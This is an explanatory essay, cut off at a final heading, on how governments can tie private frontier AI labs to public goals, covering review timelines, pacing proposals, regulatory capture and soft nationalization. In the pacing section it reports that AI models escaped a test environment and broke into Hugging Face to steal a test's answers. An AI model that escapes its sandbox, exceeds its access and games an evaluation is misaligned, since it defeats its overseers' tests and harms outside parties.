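# Whether Private Frontier AI Can Be Tied to Public Purpose Fast Enough

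## What it means to link private AI labs to public goals

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The group is small and its membership keeps changing. Third Way, a Washington think tank, counted seven frontier models in its guide for lawmakers, while the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five labs. Governments want to use these models for defense, cybersecurity, science and public services, and want protection from the harm the models could do, but they train almost none of them. Linking the labs to public goals means arranging for privately built models to serve ends that a government has set, and for the government to see the dangers early enough to act.

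### What the labs have and what the state has

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, and universities built one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses a hand-picked list rather than a census. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95, so officials cannot learn how a leading model works just by reading public material.

Private firms also own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Their share rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year over that period, while private ones grew by 2.7. Much of the capacity belongs to cloud companies rather than to the labs. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, for example, rents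 from such firms, so a government that bargains with a lab is often also bargaining indirectly with the company that supplies the lab's computing power.

The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the U.S. government spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025, while private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024. Quartz cites a newer private figure of $285.9 billion from the latest Stanford index. These figures are not quite comparable, since the private ones cover much besides research and the public one excludes defense, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap of more than thirty to one.

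Government is short of AI experts too. Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on AI in the Biden White House, write in *The AI Grand Bargain* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that the administration hired hundreds of AI experts, many of whom have since lost their jobs or left.

The government's resources are harder to count. Data centers need power, and federal, state and local authorities control the permits for the plants and transmission lines that supply it. The government also has the means to fight foreign spies. Labs underspend on security because a lab that pays for enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind a rival that does not, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025). The Cipher Brief points out that the most valuable target may be a model the public has never seen, because labs develop and use their newest systems internally first.

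Governments also have classified information that private labs lack. Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are trying to break into the labs, and weapons scientists know which answers about a nuclear device are correct. Anthropic has worked with the Department of Energy and with CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests frontier models, to check whether models hold dangerous nuclear knowledge, because a company without access to nuclear secrets could not grade that test alone.

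Legal authority also matters because two labs that agree to hold back a dangerous model may be breaking antitrust law. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point to section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Section 708 lets the president bring competitors together to make such an agreement and gives the companies that join a defense against antitrust suits. Section 705 lets the president survey companies, which could include asking labs about models they use only in-house.

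### The case for a grand bargain

Each side has things the other cannot easily buy or build. Buchanan and Collins base a proposal on this, and they begin by conceding that leaving AI to the private sector worked. Nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate customers, so the state had to pay for them. AI had customers right away, and investors funded it on a scale that would once have required public money.

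They think the hands-off model no longer suffices because AI labs now need inputs that money alone cannot secure. The clearest example is electricity. They cite an estimate by Anthropic that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about what Argentina uses, and note that the country added almost none between 2005 and 2020. Labs also need researchers. In a Georgetown University study covering 2010 to 2021, 70 percent of the top AI researchers based in the United States came from abroad, so much of the supply depends on visa policy. (Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country fell 80 percent in the last year alone.) The third input is security, above all for model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model, because a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training.

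Under the bargain, the state would speed up permits and grid connections, keep admitting foreign talent, share intelligence on hacking attempts and help labs vet their staff, so that the labs could keep growing. In exchange, the labs would lend engineers to help the military and intelligence agencies use frontier models, meet strict security standards for that work, and test new models more deeply with CAISI. The state would get a capability it cannot build and enough technical understanding to judge, under tight deadlines, whether a risk calls for sweeping regulation. Buchanan and Collins warn that inventing a technology does not guarantee mastering it, as with the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany was first to use well.

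Their model for the relationship is the American railroad of the 1800s. Private companies did most of the planning and building, while the government organized permits and set rules for track gauges, air brakes and car couplings.

The argument's points about power and theft hold on their own, but its urgency comes mostly from competition with China, a premise that is open to dispute. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in the technology. There is also a possible conflict of interest, since Buchanan discloses that he advises Anthropic, the 50-gigawatt figure is the company's own, and Anthropic (2025) had already asked Washington to treat powerful AI as a critical national asset. None of this makes the proposal wrong, but an independent estimate of the power shortage would strengthen it.

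Buchanan and Collins rely on the safeguards in a 2024 presidential memorandum to keep military use within limits that developers can accept. The larger gap is that they do not say what happens when a lab wants tighter limits than the president does, and within months Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over that issue.

### Public purpose, and who may define it

A public purpose is a goal that a government sets for its public. One example is repairing software flaws in hospitals and dams before attackers find them. Another is medical research, especially on diseases with too few patients to repay a company's investment. A defense ministry may want better logistics or faster analysis of satellite images. Nearly every government wants to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as one person using a model to engineer a deadly pathogen.

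These goals can conflict, so someone has to rank them. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both a hospital's defenders and its attackers, which means that releasing it widely serves one goal but undermines another.

In the United States, the executive usually ranks public goals, and it can act within a day and reverse itself as quickly. Congress has a stronger claim to that role because it writes the statutes and appropriates the money, but it has seldom acted on it. Courts decide whether an agency had the authority it used, but they don't set goals. In the Anthropic dispute, two federal courts gave conflicting early rulings. Voters choose the people who rank the goals, and between elections they have less precise ways to exert pressure, such as opposing local projects. Frazier and Rozenshtein connect a growing public backlash with infrastructure projects that have slowed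 or stopped.

The labs are missing from this list, and some of them agree that they should not decide alone. In a blueprint for federal rules, OpenAI says it wants representative government to decide how society manages frontier risks. Anthropic's chief executive asks for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Critics doubt that a company can write its own rules neutrally. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's worry may be genuine but observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow.

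It is harder to decide what a lab may refuse. In the Hudson Institute report *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried argues that defining terms such as "weapon" or "human in the loop" requires legal and political judgments, which democracies assign to legislatures, courts and military authorities rather than to a vendor's terms of service. According to Fried, Anthropic holds that developers cannot disclaim responsibility for what customers do with their systems. Both positions can be right up to a point. Companies are ordinarily free to decline a sale, and doing so doesn't define public purpose as long as the buyer can go elsewhere. But with roughly five sellers, one refusal can change what a government can do.

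### Five means of connection

Labs and governments connect in five main ways.

- Contracts fix what a lab supplies, at what price and with what limits on use. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026) proposes minimum clauses for them, covering scope, audits, incident reports and enforceable remedies.
- Access to models lets people outside the lab use or examine a model on special terms, sometimes before its release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates access for governments, for independent evaluators who test safety, and for the cyber defenders who hunt for flaws.
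- Security clearances are official permissions to see classified information, and a company site needs its own equivalent. Without them an agency cannot tell a lab's engineers what a foreign spy service is after, or show them the secret problem it wants a model to solve.
- Standards are agreed ways to build, test or secure a model, so that a result from one lab means the same as a result from another. They can stay voluntary, or a contract or statute can make them binding.
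- Shared institutions pool money, staff or machines from both sides. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data partly donated by companies, supported more than 600 projects in a two-year pilot.

### Designed links and default links

Any of these means can be part of a plan or can accumulate without one. A designed link has a stated goal, published rules and a responsible body, while a default link builds up from separate deals, crises and phone calls.

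In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order setting up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, called on the morning of the ceremony to object that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already in the air, the White House canceled it. Less than two weeks later Trump signed an order under the same title, Executive Order 14409. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the government gets access even without a formal process, but through back channels and on terms that change from case to case.

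A designed link differs from a default one in three visible ways: outsiders can read the rules, a named body is accountable for the results, and similar cases are treated alike, for reasons that people can contest. The American arrangement in 2026 did poorly on all three.

The administration finished its framework for voluntary model reviews in August, but officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish it, Semafor reported. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered or who was allowed to see it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help people train models to evade it. But that does not explain hiding which companies the process covers. Firms outside the briefings had little basis for deciding whether to volunteer.

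The responsible body would be CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three of the center's senior officials to answer to two presidential advisers. Some observers expect the move to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, and they may be right. A testing body under the White House could still be deliberately designed, but when officials report informally, nobody outside can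 tell who would answer for a bad decision.

Two cases from June 2026 bear on equal treatment. The government put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury secretary. Later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit a launch to roughly 20 partners that officials had approved. The Next Web (2026) quotes an industry representative asking for "a formal process" in place of one-off decisions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian institute wary of regulation in general, says the ad hoc approach lacks due process, predictability and oversight by Congress. Since both Cato and the industry's own lobby are asking for procedure, the complaint is not just a wish for more government.

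A designed link can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before every release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on whether CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A default link also has the advantage of speed, since a cabinet secretary can call a lab the same day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) estimates that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

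## Measuring how much time there is

Whether an arrangement is quick enough depends on how often someone has to repeat the work and how fast the models change in the meantime. A cabinet secretary can call a lab the same day and Congress may need years, but an official can't judge from those times alone.

### Set-up time and per-model time

Set-up time is spent once to create a channel between a lab and the government, such as by negotiating a framework contract or clearing a building for secret work. Per-model time is spent again on each new model, such as by testing it or approving it for government networks.

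Set-up time is spread over every model that later passes through the channel. If set-up takes 175 days, it averages 17.5 days per model over ten models and less than two over a hundred. Per-model time isn't spread this way, so a 30-day approval adds 30 days for the hundredth model just as it does for the first.

Repeating the approval for each model does more harm when new models come out more often. If approval takes *p* days and a new model comes out every *T* days, an agency that starts each approval on the release date has the newest model for a fraction 1 − *p*/*T* of the time, as long as *p* is less than *T*. With a 30-day approval and a new model every 90 days, the agency is up to date two-thirds of the time. If models come out every 40 days, that falls to a quarter. If they come out every 30 days or faster, the agency never has the newest model, even if every approval runs on schedule.

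"Quickly enough" then means that the set-up will finish before the need it serves arrives, and that *p* is well below *T*. Being one model behind is often harmless, so *T* should be the interval between models whose differences matter for the job. A records office loses little by running last quarter's model, but a team defending a network against attackers who have this month's model may lose a lot.

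Some set-up work also has to be repeated. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it. A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they reach the top score. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, according to *Changelog* (2026), a running list of new models kept by the data vendor DemandSphere. The order allows for this by directing agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so the work is partly recurring.

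### How fast the models are changing

The simplest measure is the interval between releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, six weeks after GPT-5.4 (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*). Its next two flagships followed after 77 and 56 days. Anthropic sells its most capable model with safeguards as Claude Fable and offers it to vetted users with fewer safeguards as Claude Mythos. Version 5 came out on June 9, 5.1 on September 1 and 5.2 on November 9, at intervals of 84 and 69 days. Google's releases were closer together, about 24 days apart on average, though three of the four were in its lower-priced Flash line. DemandSphere dates Gemini 3.6 Flash to July 21, 3.7 Flash to August 13, 3.8 Flash to September 2 and Gemini 4 Argon to September 30.

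Counting releases overstates how often capability jumps. DemandSphere's list grew from 40 models on April 9 to 116 on September 30, but some of the additions were older models that it had left out. Others were the same model listed twice, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 came in three tiers at three prices. Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash and had it use more computation on each answer. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in September, did slightly worse on tests of coding and computer use than GPT-5.6 Sol did in July.

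A minor update can also change a model substantially, and a reviewer who approves minor updates without checking them would miss this. The Chinese lab Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, which it had released two months earlier, and changed only the later stages of training. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent.

Benchmarks come closer to measuring capability. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 35.4 percent in April and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September, 133 days later. But test conditions can distort such comparisons. In Anthropic's own figures, one mid-tier model's score on a test of command-line work rose from 10.3 to 70.6 percent from one version to the next. DemandSphere left out the lower figure because it judged that a change in the testing software was a more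 likely explanation than a real 60-point gain.

Growth in computing capacity is another measure. It tracks the computing power available to companies for training and running models, but not improvements in method. Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of private clusters grew 2.7-fold a year up to 2025. At that rate, capacity rises by about 60 percent in 175 days.

AI is also starting to speed up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). If that effect grows, every interval above will shorten, so an agency ought to check whether its timetable would still work if models arrived in half the time.

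### From Mythos to the accord in 175 days

The US response to one AI model illustrates these durations. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the federal review framework of August to that announcement.

The table below lists the government's steps alongside the leading models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in the meantime. It includes only Anthropic's two top lines, Opus and Fable, and OpenAI's best model at each date. A model with two names is counted once.

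| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since April 7 | Leading models released since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos | April 7 | 0 | |
| Labs agree to testing by CAISI | May | 24 to 54 | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| President signs Executive Order 14409 | June 2 | 56 | Opus 4.8 |
| Agencies finish the review framework | August 1 | 116 | Fable 5, GPT-5.6, Opus 5 |
| Labs sign a voluntary accord at the White House | September 29 | 175 | Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 |

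Two companies made nine releases in 175 days, or about one every 19 days. Including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs would raise the total. But not all nine releases advanced the frontier, since Anthropic said Opus 5.5 was at about the level of Fable 5.1 on most work.

Semafor reported that the agencies produced the framework within the 60 days the order gave them. The avoidable delay came earlier, when the president called off the signing on May 21 and the order slipped by 12 days. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* recounts that the planned review window shrank from 90 days to 30 during that time. This was an excellent trade for the labs, which gave up 12 days of set-up time once and saved as many as 60 days on every later model, while government reviewers lost that time.

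The labs signed the accord 17 days after Amodei published his first call for slower development on September 12, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The accord was voluntary and needed no vote or rulemaking, which helps explain why this last step was quick.

At least some of the nine models were examined, because CAISI was already testing models before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* names Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies taking part. But a lab with a model ready in July had no finished framework to follow, and in September only the companies that the White House had briefed could follow one.

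Anthropic meanwhile gave more than forty companies access to Mythos in April so that they could repair their software. On the day Trump signed the order, it announced access for 150 more organizations in 15 countries, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The official method for choosing such partners arrived 60 days later. So for almost four months, a company decided which hospitals, banks and utilities would get the first chance to defend themselves. It may have chosen well, and waiting for the government would have left them all exposed for longer.

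### A 30-day review and a 24-day interval

The order lets a lab give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Google released four models over 71 days, from late July to the end of September, about 24 days apart. If one team had reviewed them in turn and used the full window each time, the reviews would have taken 120 days, and the queue would have kept growing.

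Reviews can overlap, though. Under Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, the average number of items in process equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one takes. With one Google model arriving every 24 days and each review taking 30 days, slightly more than one Google model would be under review on average. Anthropic and OpenAI, together producing one leading model every 19 days, would add one or two more. The government would therefore need enough testers, secure computers and cleared staff for about three reviews at once. Under the 90-day draft, it would have needed enough for eight or nine.

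With that capacity, a 30-day review need not reduce the number of models released in a year, but it delays each one by up to a month. Agencies that run their own checks after release face a harder problem. If an agency had begun a 30-day approval of Gemini 3.7 Flash on its release date, August 13, it would have finished ten days after Google released 3.8 Flash. In that case the agency would have lost little, since the newer model scored 59 on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 56 for the older one.

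These sums probably overstate the real load. Thirty days is a maximum, variants of one model could share a review, and only models above the cyber threshold count. Outsiders can't calculate the size of the overstatement because that threshold is classified. Labs can't either without asking, which is one reason the order lets developers consult the government about a model still in development.

The improvised reviews were shorter than the formal window. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on June 12 to comply with the export controls and restored general access on July 1, after 19 days. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to its approved partners for roughly two weeks before the public release on July 9. Neither company could have scheduled those delays, because officials imposed them case by case. A lab might reasonably prefer a predictable month-long delay to an unpredictable two-week one, particularly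 if customers have already built products on the model it has to withdraw.

### Slowing development instead

Government can also gain time if the labs slow down. A longer interval between models helps a reviewer as much as a shorter review does, and it gives everyone else more time to prepare.

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison 2026). Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

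The letter asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not call on any company to slow down now, so it asks for less than its title suggests. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing later rather than a pause, with a third party able to verify that everyone had slowed.

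Verification matters because of the labs' incentives, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two labs would both prefer that both go slowly. Each still does better by racing, because it gains customers if its rival slows and loses less if its rival races. Both therefore race and end up with the outcome they like less. A promise to slow down doesn't change this, because neither lab can see whether the other is keeping it. Reliable inspection, together with a penalty for cheating, could change the incentives.

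Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that pacing is also needed to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. The aftermath of Mythos supports him. According to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, by September software maintainers had fixed less than 1 percent of the flaws the model had found. People still did most of the checking and repair, so faster discovery mainly lengthened their backlog.

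In November, Amodei proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to help build the next one. He wants Congress to require this of every frontier lab. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors, which then design better ones still. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, explains that safety and security teams may still use the new model during the wait. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

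The wait applies to each model and delays the lab's own research. A 30-day government review would fit inside a 60-day wait without delaying that research further, but it would outlast Anthropic's 14-day wait. The Straits Times interprets the difference between the 60-day and 14-day waits as a sign of pressure from investors.

It is unclear how much time the full wait would add. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. The figures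 depend on the assumptions of one forecasting model, and the delay would be longer if each new AI model were far ahead of the last. If the 126-day estimate is right, the delay would be only slightly longer than the 116 days Washington took to finish a framework after the Mythos announcement.

Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait hardly counts as slowing. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 84 days. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the right response is to stop the car.

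OpenAI's proposal ties the pace of development to evidence rather than fixed dates. It would set shared limits on how capable systems may become, and labs would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing the next limit. Amodei's plan also includes capability thresholds. Thresholds delay development at the points where it becomes dangerous, but they rely on tests that can still tell strong models apart, and recent models have been reaching the top scores on such tests within months. A waiting period is less precise but easier to check.

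Labs and officials fear that an American slowdown would hand China the lead in AI. Estimates of the American lead vary, and Amodei puts it at rarely more than six to twelve months. In independent testing in July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only seven weeks earlier. That comparison understates the gap, because Anthropic already had stronger models. But if the lead is nearer six months than twelve, a 126-day delay would use up most of it unless export controls slowed China too, as Amodei wants, or China agreed to similar limits.

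### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, objects to the government's role. In September he told the labs that if they feared superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. He rejected their request for an antitrust waiver, saying it would let them form a cartel, and argued that product liability already constrained them, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). But antitrust law may forbid the labs from agreeing not to build superintelligence, and a lab that acts alone faces the incentive problem described above.

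After the November essay, Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit its biggest firms. He argued that a large lab with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but that these requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

According to Parekh, Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a custom model at an insurance firm would be exempt. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The two replies are hard to combine, because exempting small models answers the objection about cost but leaves the risk VandeHei and Allen describe, while covering them would make Sacks right about the burden. An exemption also wouldn't settle the concern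 about capture, since a startup would face the full cost just as it became good enough to compete with Anthropic.

Other parts of the plan fit the charge of capture less well. A captured rule would typically shield compliant companies from lawsuits or stricter state laws. Amodei says that compliance should give no such protection and that states should remain free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), often a critic of Anthropic, agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and adds that liability is not enough on its own, because the incentives do not line up. Anthropic's six-week delay is also some evidence of sincerity in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem not to have minded the delay much, since the company's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

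Some of the people most suspicious of Amodei want more regulation than Sacks does. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is necessary, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom, and sees that as a reason for someone outside the industry to set the pace. They object to the industry writing the rules, and a legislature could meet that objection by drafting its own.

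A mandatory slowdown also takes time to draft and set up. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Until Congress acts, the only waiting period in force is the 14 days that Anthropic chose for itself and can drop at any time.

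## Choosing how closely to tie the labs to the state

Companies already serve some public goals because customers pay them to. An official with little time should therefore first work out which goals require tying the labs to the state at all, and then decide how close those ties should be.

### Which goals profit already serves

In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ask who will pay the labs and what those customers want. They divide the market into businesses, consumers, governments and the labs' own internal use. Labs build what their best customers pay for. Those customers will pay for a safer model if they suffer when a model misbehaves, but mostly won't if the damage falls on someone else.

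Businesses do well on this test. A power company faces lawsuits and angry regulators if its AI system disrupts the grid, so it wants a reliable model and a security team to monitor it. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, and OpenAI expects them to supply about 40 percent of its revenue by 2030. CNAS thinks this could start a race to the top, with labs competing to show that their models are dependable. But buyers can't easily tell which models are dependable. Labs publish a technical summary called a model card with each release, but the cards follow no common format and seem to be written for other developers. Some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies because they can't price the risk. Independent certification and clearer liability rules would help, and neither requires a special relationship between the government and any lab.

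Consumers put less pressure on labs. Someone using a chatbot may worry about a leak of their own data but has little reason to worry that the same model could help a stranger attack a water system. Governments take a broader view of catastrophe because they would have to deal with one. Private buyers may also copy the safety terms in government contracts. But governments can also push labs to remove safeguards, which was the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

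A model used only inside a lab has no outside customers. If it could pick winning stocks, the lab might earn more by trading on its advice than by selling access, and then nobody outside would examine it. CNAS wants labs to be required to tell CAISI about certain severe risks, including those in models they never sell. Competition also gives labs a reason to drop safeguards. According to reports CNAS cites, safeguards account for 5 to 16 percent of the computing cost of running a leading model, so a lab that drops them can charge less than one that keeps them.

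Some goals have no paying customer. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, point out that technology companies have spent billions on choosing which videos and advertisements people see and far less on improving veterans' benefits. Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, replies that hunger and disease are bad for business, so any company rich enough to build frontier AI has a reason to fight them. That is true of business as a whole, but each company gets only a little of the benefit and its rivals share the rest without paying, so each will still spend too little.

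An official can therefore take office software, coding tools and reliability for ordinary business customers off the list of goals. The remaining goals are research nobody will buy, military and intelligence work that depends on secrets, visibility into the models labs don't release, and some way to slow the race between labs.

### Voluntary cooperation and purchase

The loosest tie is a voluntary commitment. A lab chooses to share a model or lend engineers, keeps control of both, and bears most of the cost. This can start within weeks, as it did when labs agreed to CAISI testing soon after the Mythos announcement. CNAS thinks voluntary commitments suit a market with only a few leading firms, since officials can meet with all of them together.

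Voluntary commitments are weak because a lab can withdraw when keeping them becomes expensive. Governments tend to respond by pressuring the labs, so the commitments are no longer voluntary in practice. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, several AI executives now believe that officials expect early access to their models and consultation before big launches, although Executive Order 14409 requires neither.

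Buying ties a lab to the state more firmly. The government pays for the right to use the model on agreed terms, while the lab still decides how to train it and when to retire it. An agency can buy an existing product fairly quickly, though clearances and security approvals may delay its use.

Buying AI from private labs fails mainly when the government becomes dependent on a supplier. Sitaraman and Pascal warn that a sole supplier can raise prices, or withhold a service because its owner disagrees with government policy. Their example is Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite network Ukraine relied on in its war with Russia. In October 2024, Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product over politics. Sixteen months later, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out because the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans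 or for fully autonomous weapons. The risk Sitaraman and Pascal identified was real, though refusing two uses is much milder than switching off a service. The Pentagon could also turn to other labs, which is the best protection a buyer has.

Even a good contract covers only what the lab sells. It does not let officials see an unreleased model or influence how fast the lab builds the next one.

### A partnership that labs want to join

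In a public-private partnership, government and companies put resources into a joint project and agree beforehand who decides what and who may use the result. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a detailed version. The US government, its allies and the leading companies would together build a very large computing cluster and train frontier models on it. Companies would bring engineers, expertise and much of the money. The government would secure land, permits and electricity, protect the site from spies, and probably keep the final say after consulting the others.

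Belfield argues that this would make the companies willing to participate because they could still profit from what they built. Their willingness matters partly for legal reasons. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government move its own orders to the front of a company's queue, and is poorly suited to directing research. Companies forced into a project could also delay it with lawsuits.

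Belfield also argued that partners would share the cost, but this argument has held up less well. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training runs might need data centers costing hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps too much for almost any single company. But according to CNAS, the big American cloud companies reported in early 2026 that they planned to spend $660 billion on AI data centers. Labs can evidently find the money, so the government's best offer is much the same as in Buchanan and Collins's bargain.

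The timetable for Belfield's pilot project is slow. Buyers would already have claimed the current generation of AI chips, so the project would order the next one. Chip designers bring out a new generation roughly every year. If the project waited a year for its chips, Anthropic and OpenAI would release about 19 leading models at their mid-2026 pace.

If the pilot succeeded, Belfield would fold the remaining private projects into the partnership, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to it. A lab that could get those chips only by joining would have no real choice, so the argument from willing participation supports the pilot but not the end point.

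Belfield ranks a private project, a national project and the allied partnership on seven properties. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse by whoever runs the AI. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, presented as a contribution to an open debate. The low mark for feasibility looks right, because Belfield's closest model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter program, which became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

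### Soft nationalization

Soft nationalization is a gradual increase in state control over labs while shareholders keep ownership. The government might require reports on large training runs, restrict who can buy a model, vet staff, claim priority on a lab's computers or ask for a seat on its board. Officials can add these measures one at a time, and more and more of the lab's decisions need their consent. The lab pays most of the cost of complying.

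The United States will probably combine such tools and seize a lab only as a last resort. Washington mainly wants control over a few things, such as hacking ability, weapons research and Chinese access, and it can get that control without running the companies. Several of them are worth trillions of dollars, and Google's lab is so entangled with the rest of the firm that the government would struggle even to define what it was taking.

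The Cairo Review agrees with this forecast and argues that the process has begun. It expects the government to start by using tests and reports to see what the labs are doing, and then to require its permission for some releases. Operational integration would follow, with labs building classified versions of their models and the government getting priority on chips and power. Seizing the labs would become a serious option only if all this failed or there was a crisis.

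The stages have not come in order. The export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 were a form of conditional permission, and the government imposed them before it had finished its testing framework. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which is close to operational integration.

Four events could speed things up, in The Cairo Review's account:

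- a model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, as Mythos arguably did;
- officials learn about a major training run too late to assess it;
- the military comes to depend on frontier models;
- China makes a breakthrough.

One objection is that this forecast treats AI as an ordinary industry with some security problems. A government that believed superintelligence was close and might escape control would probably find the money and legal authority for a takeover. That seems right, but governments rarely change their minds so completely in a few weeks. Officials would probably try the smaller tools first, and whether a takeover followed would depend partly on how well those worked.

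The main failure is that control can grow without anyone deciding who holds it. In the Fable 5 case, a cloud company, the lab, several agencies and the White House improvised a decision together. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators", because they host the models and see how customers use them. It also warns that each discretionary intervention gives foreign customers another reason to choose Chinese open models, which Washington can't withdraw.

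#### Public shareholdings

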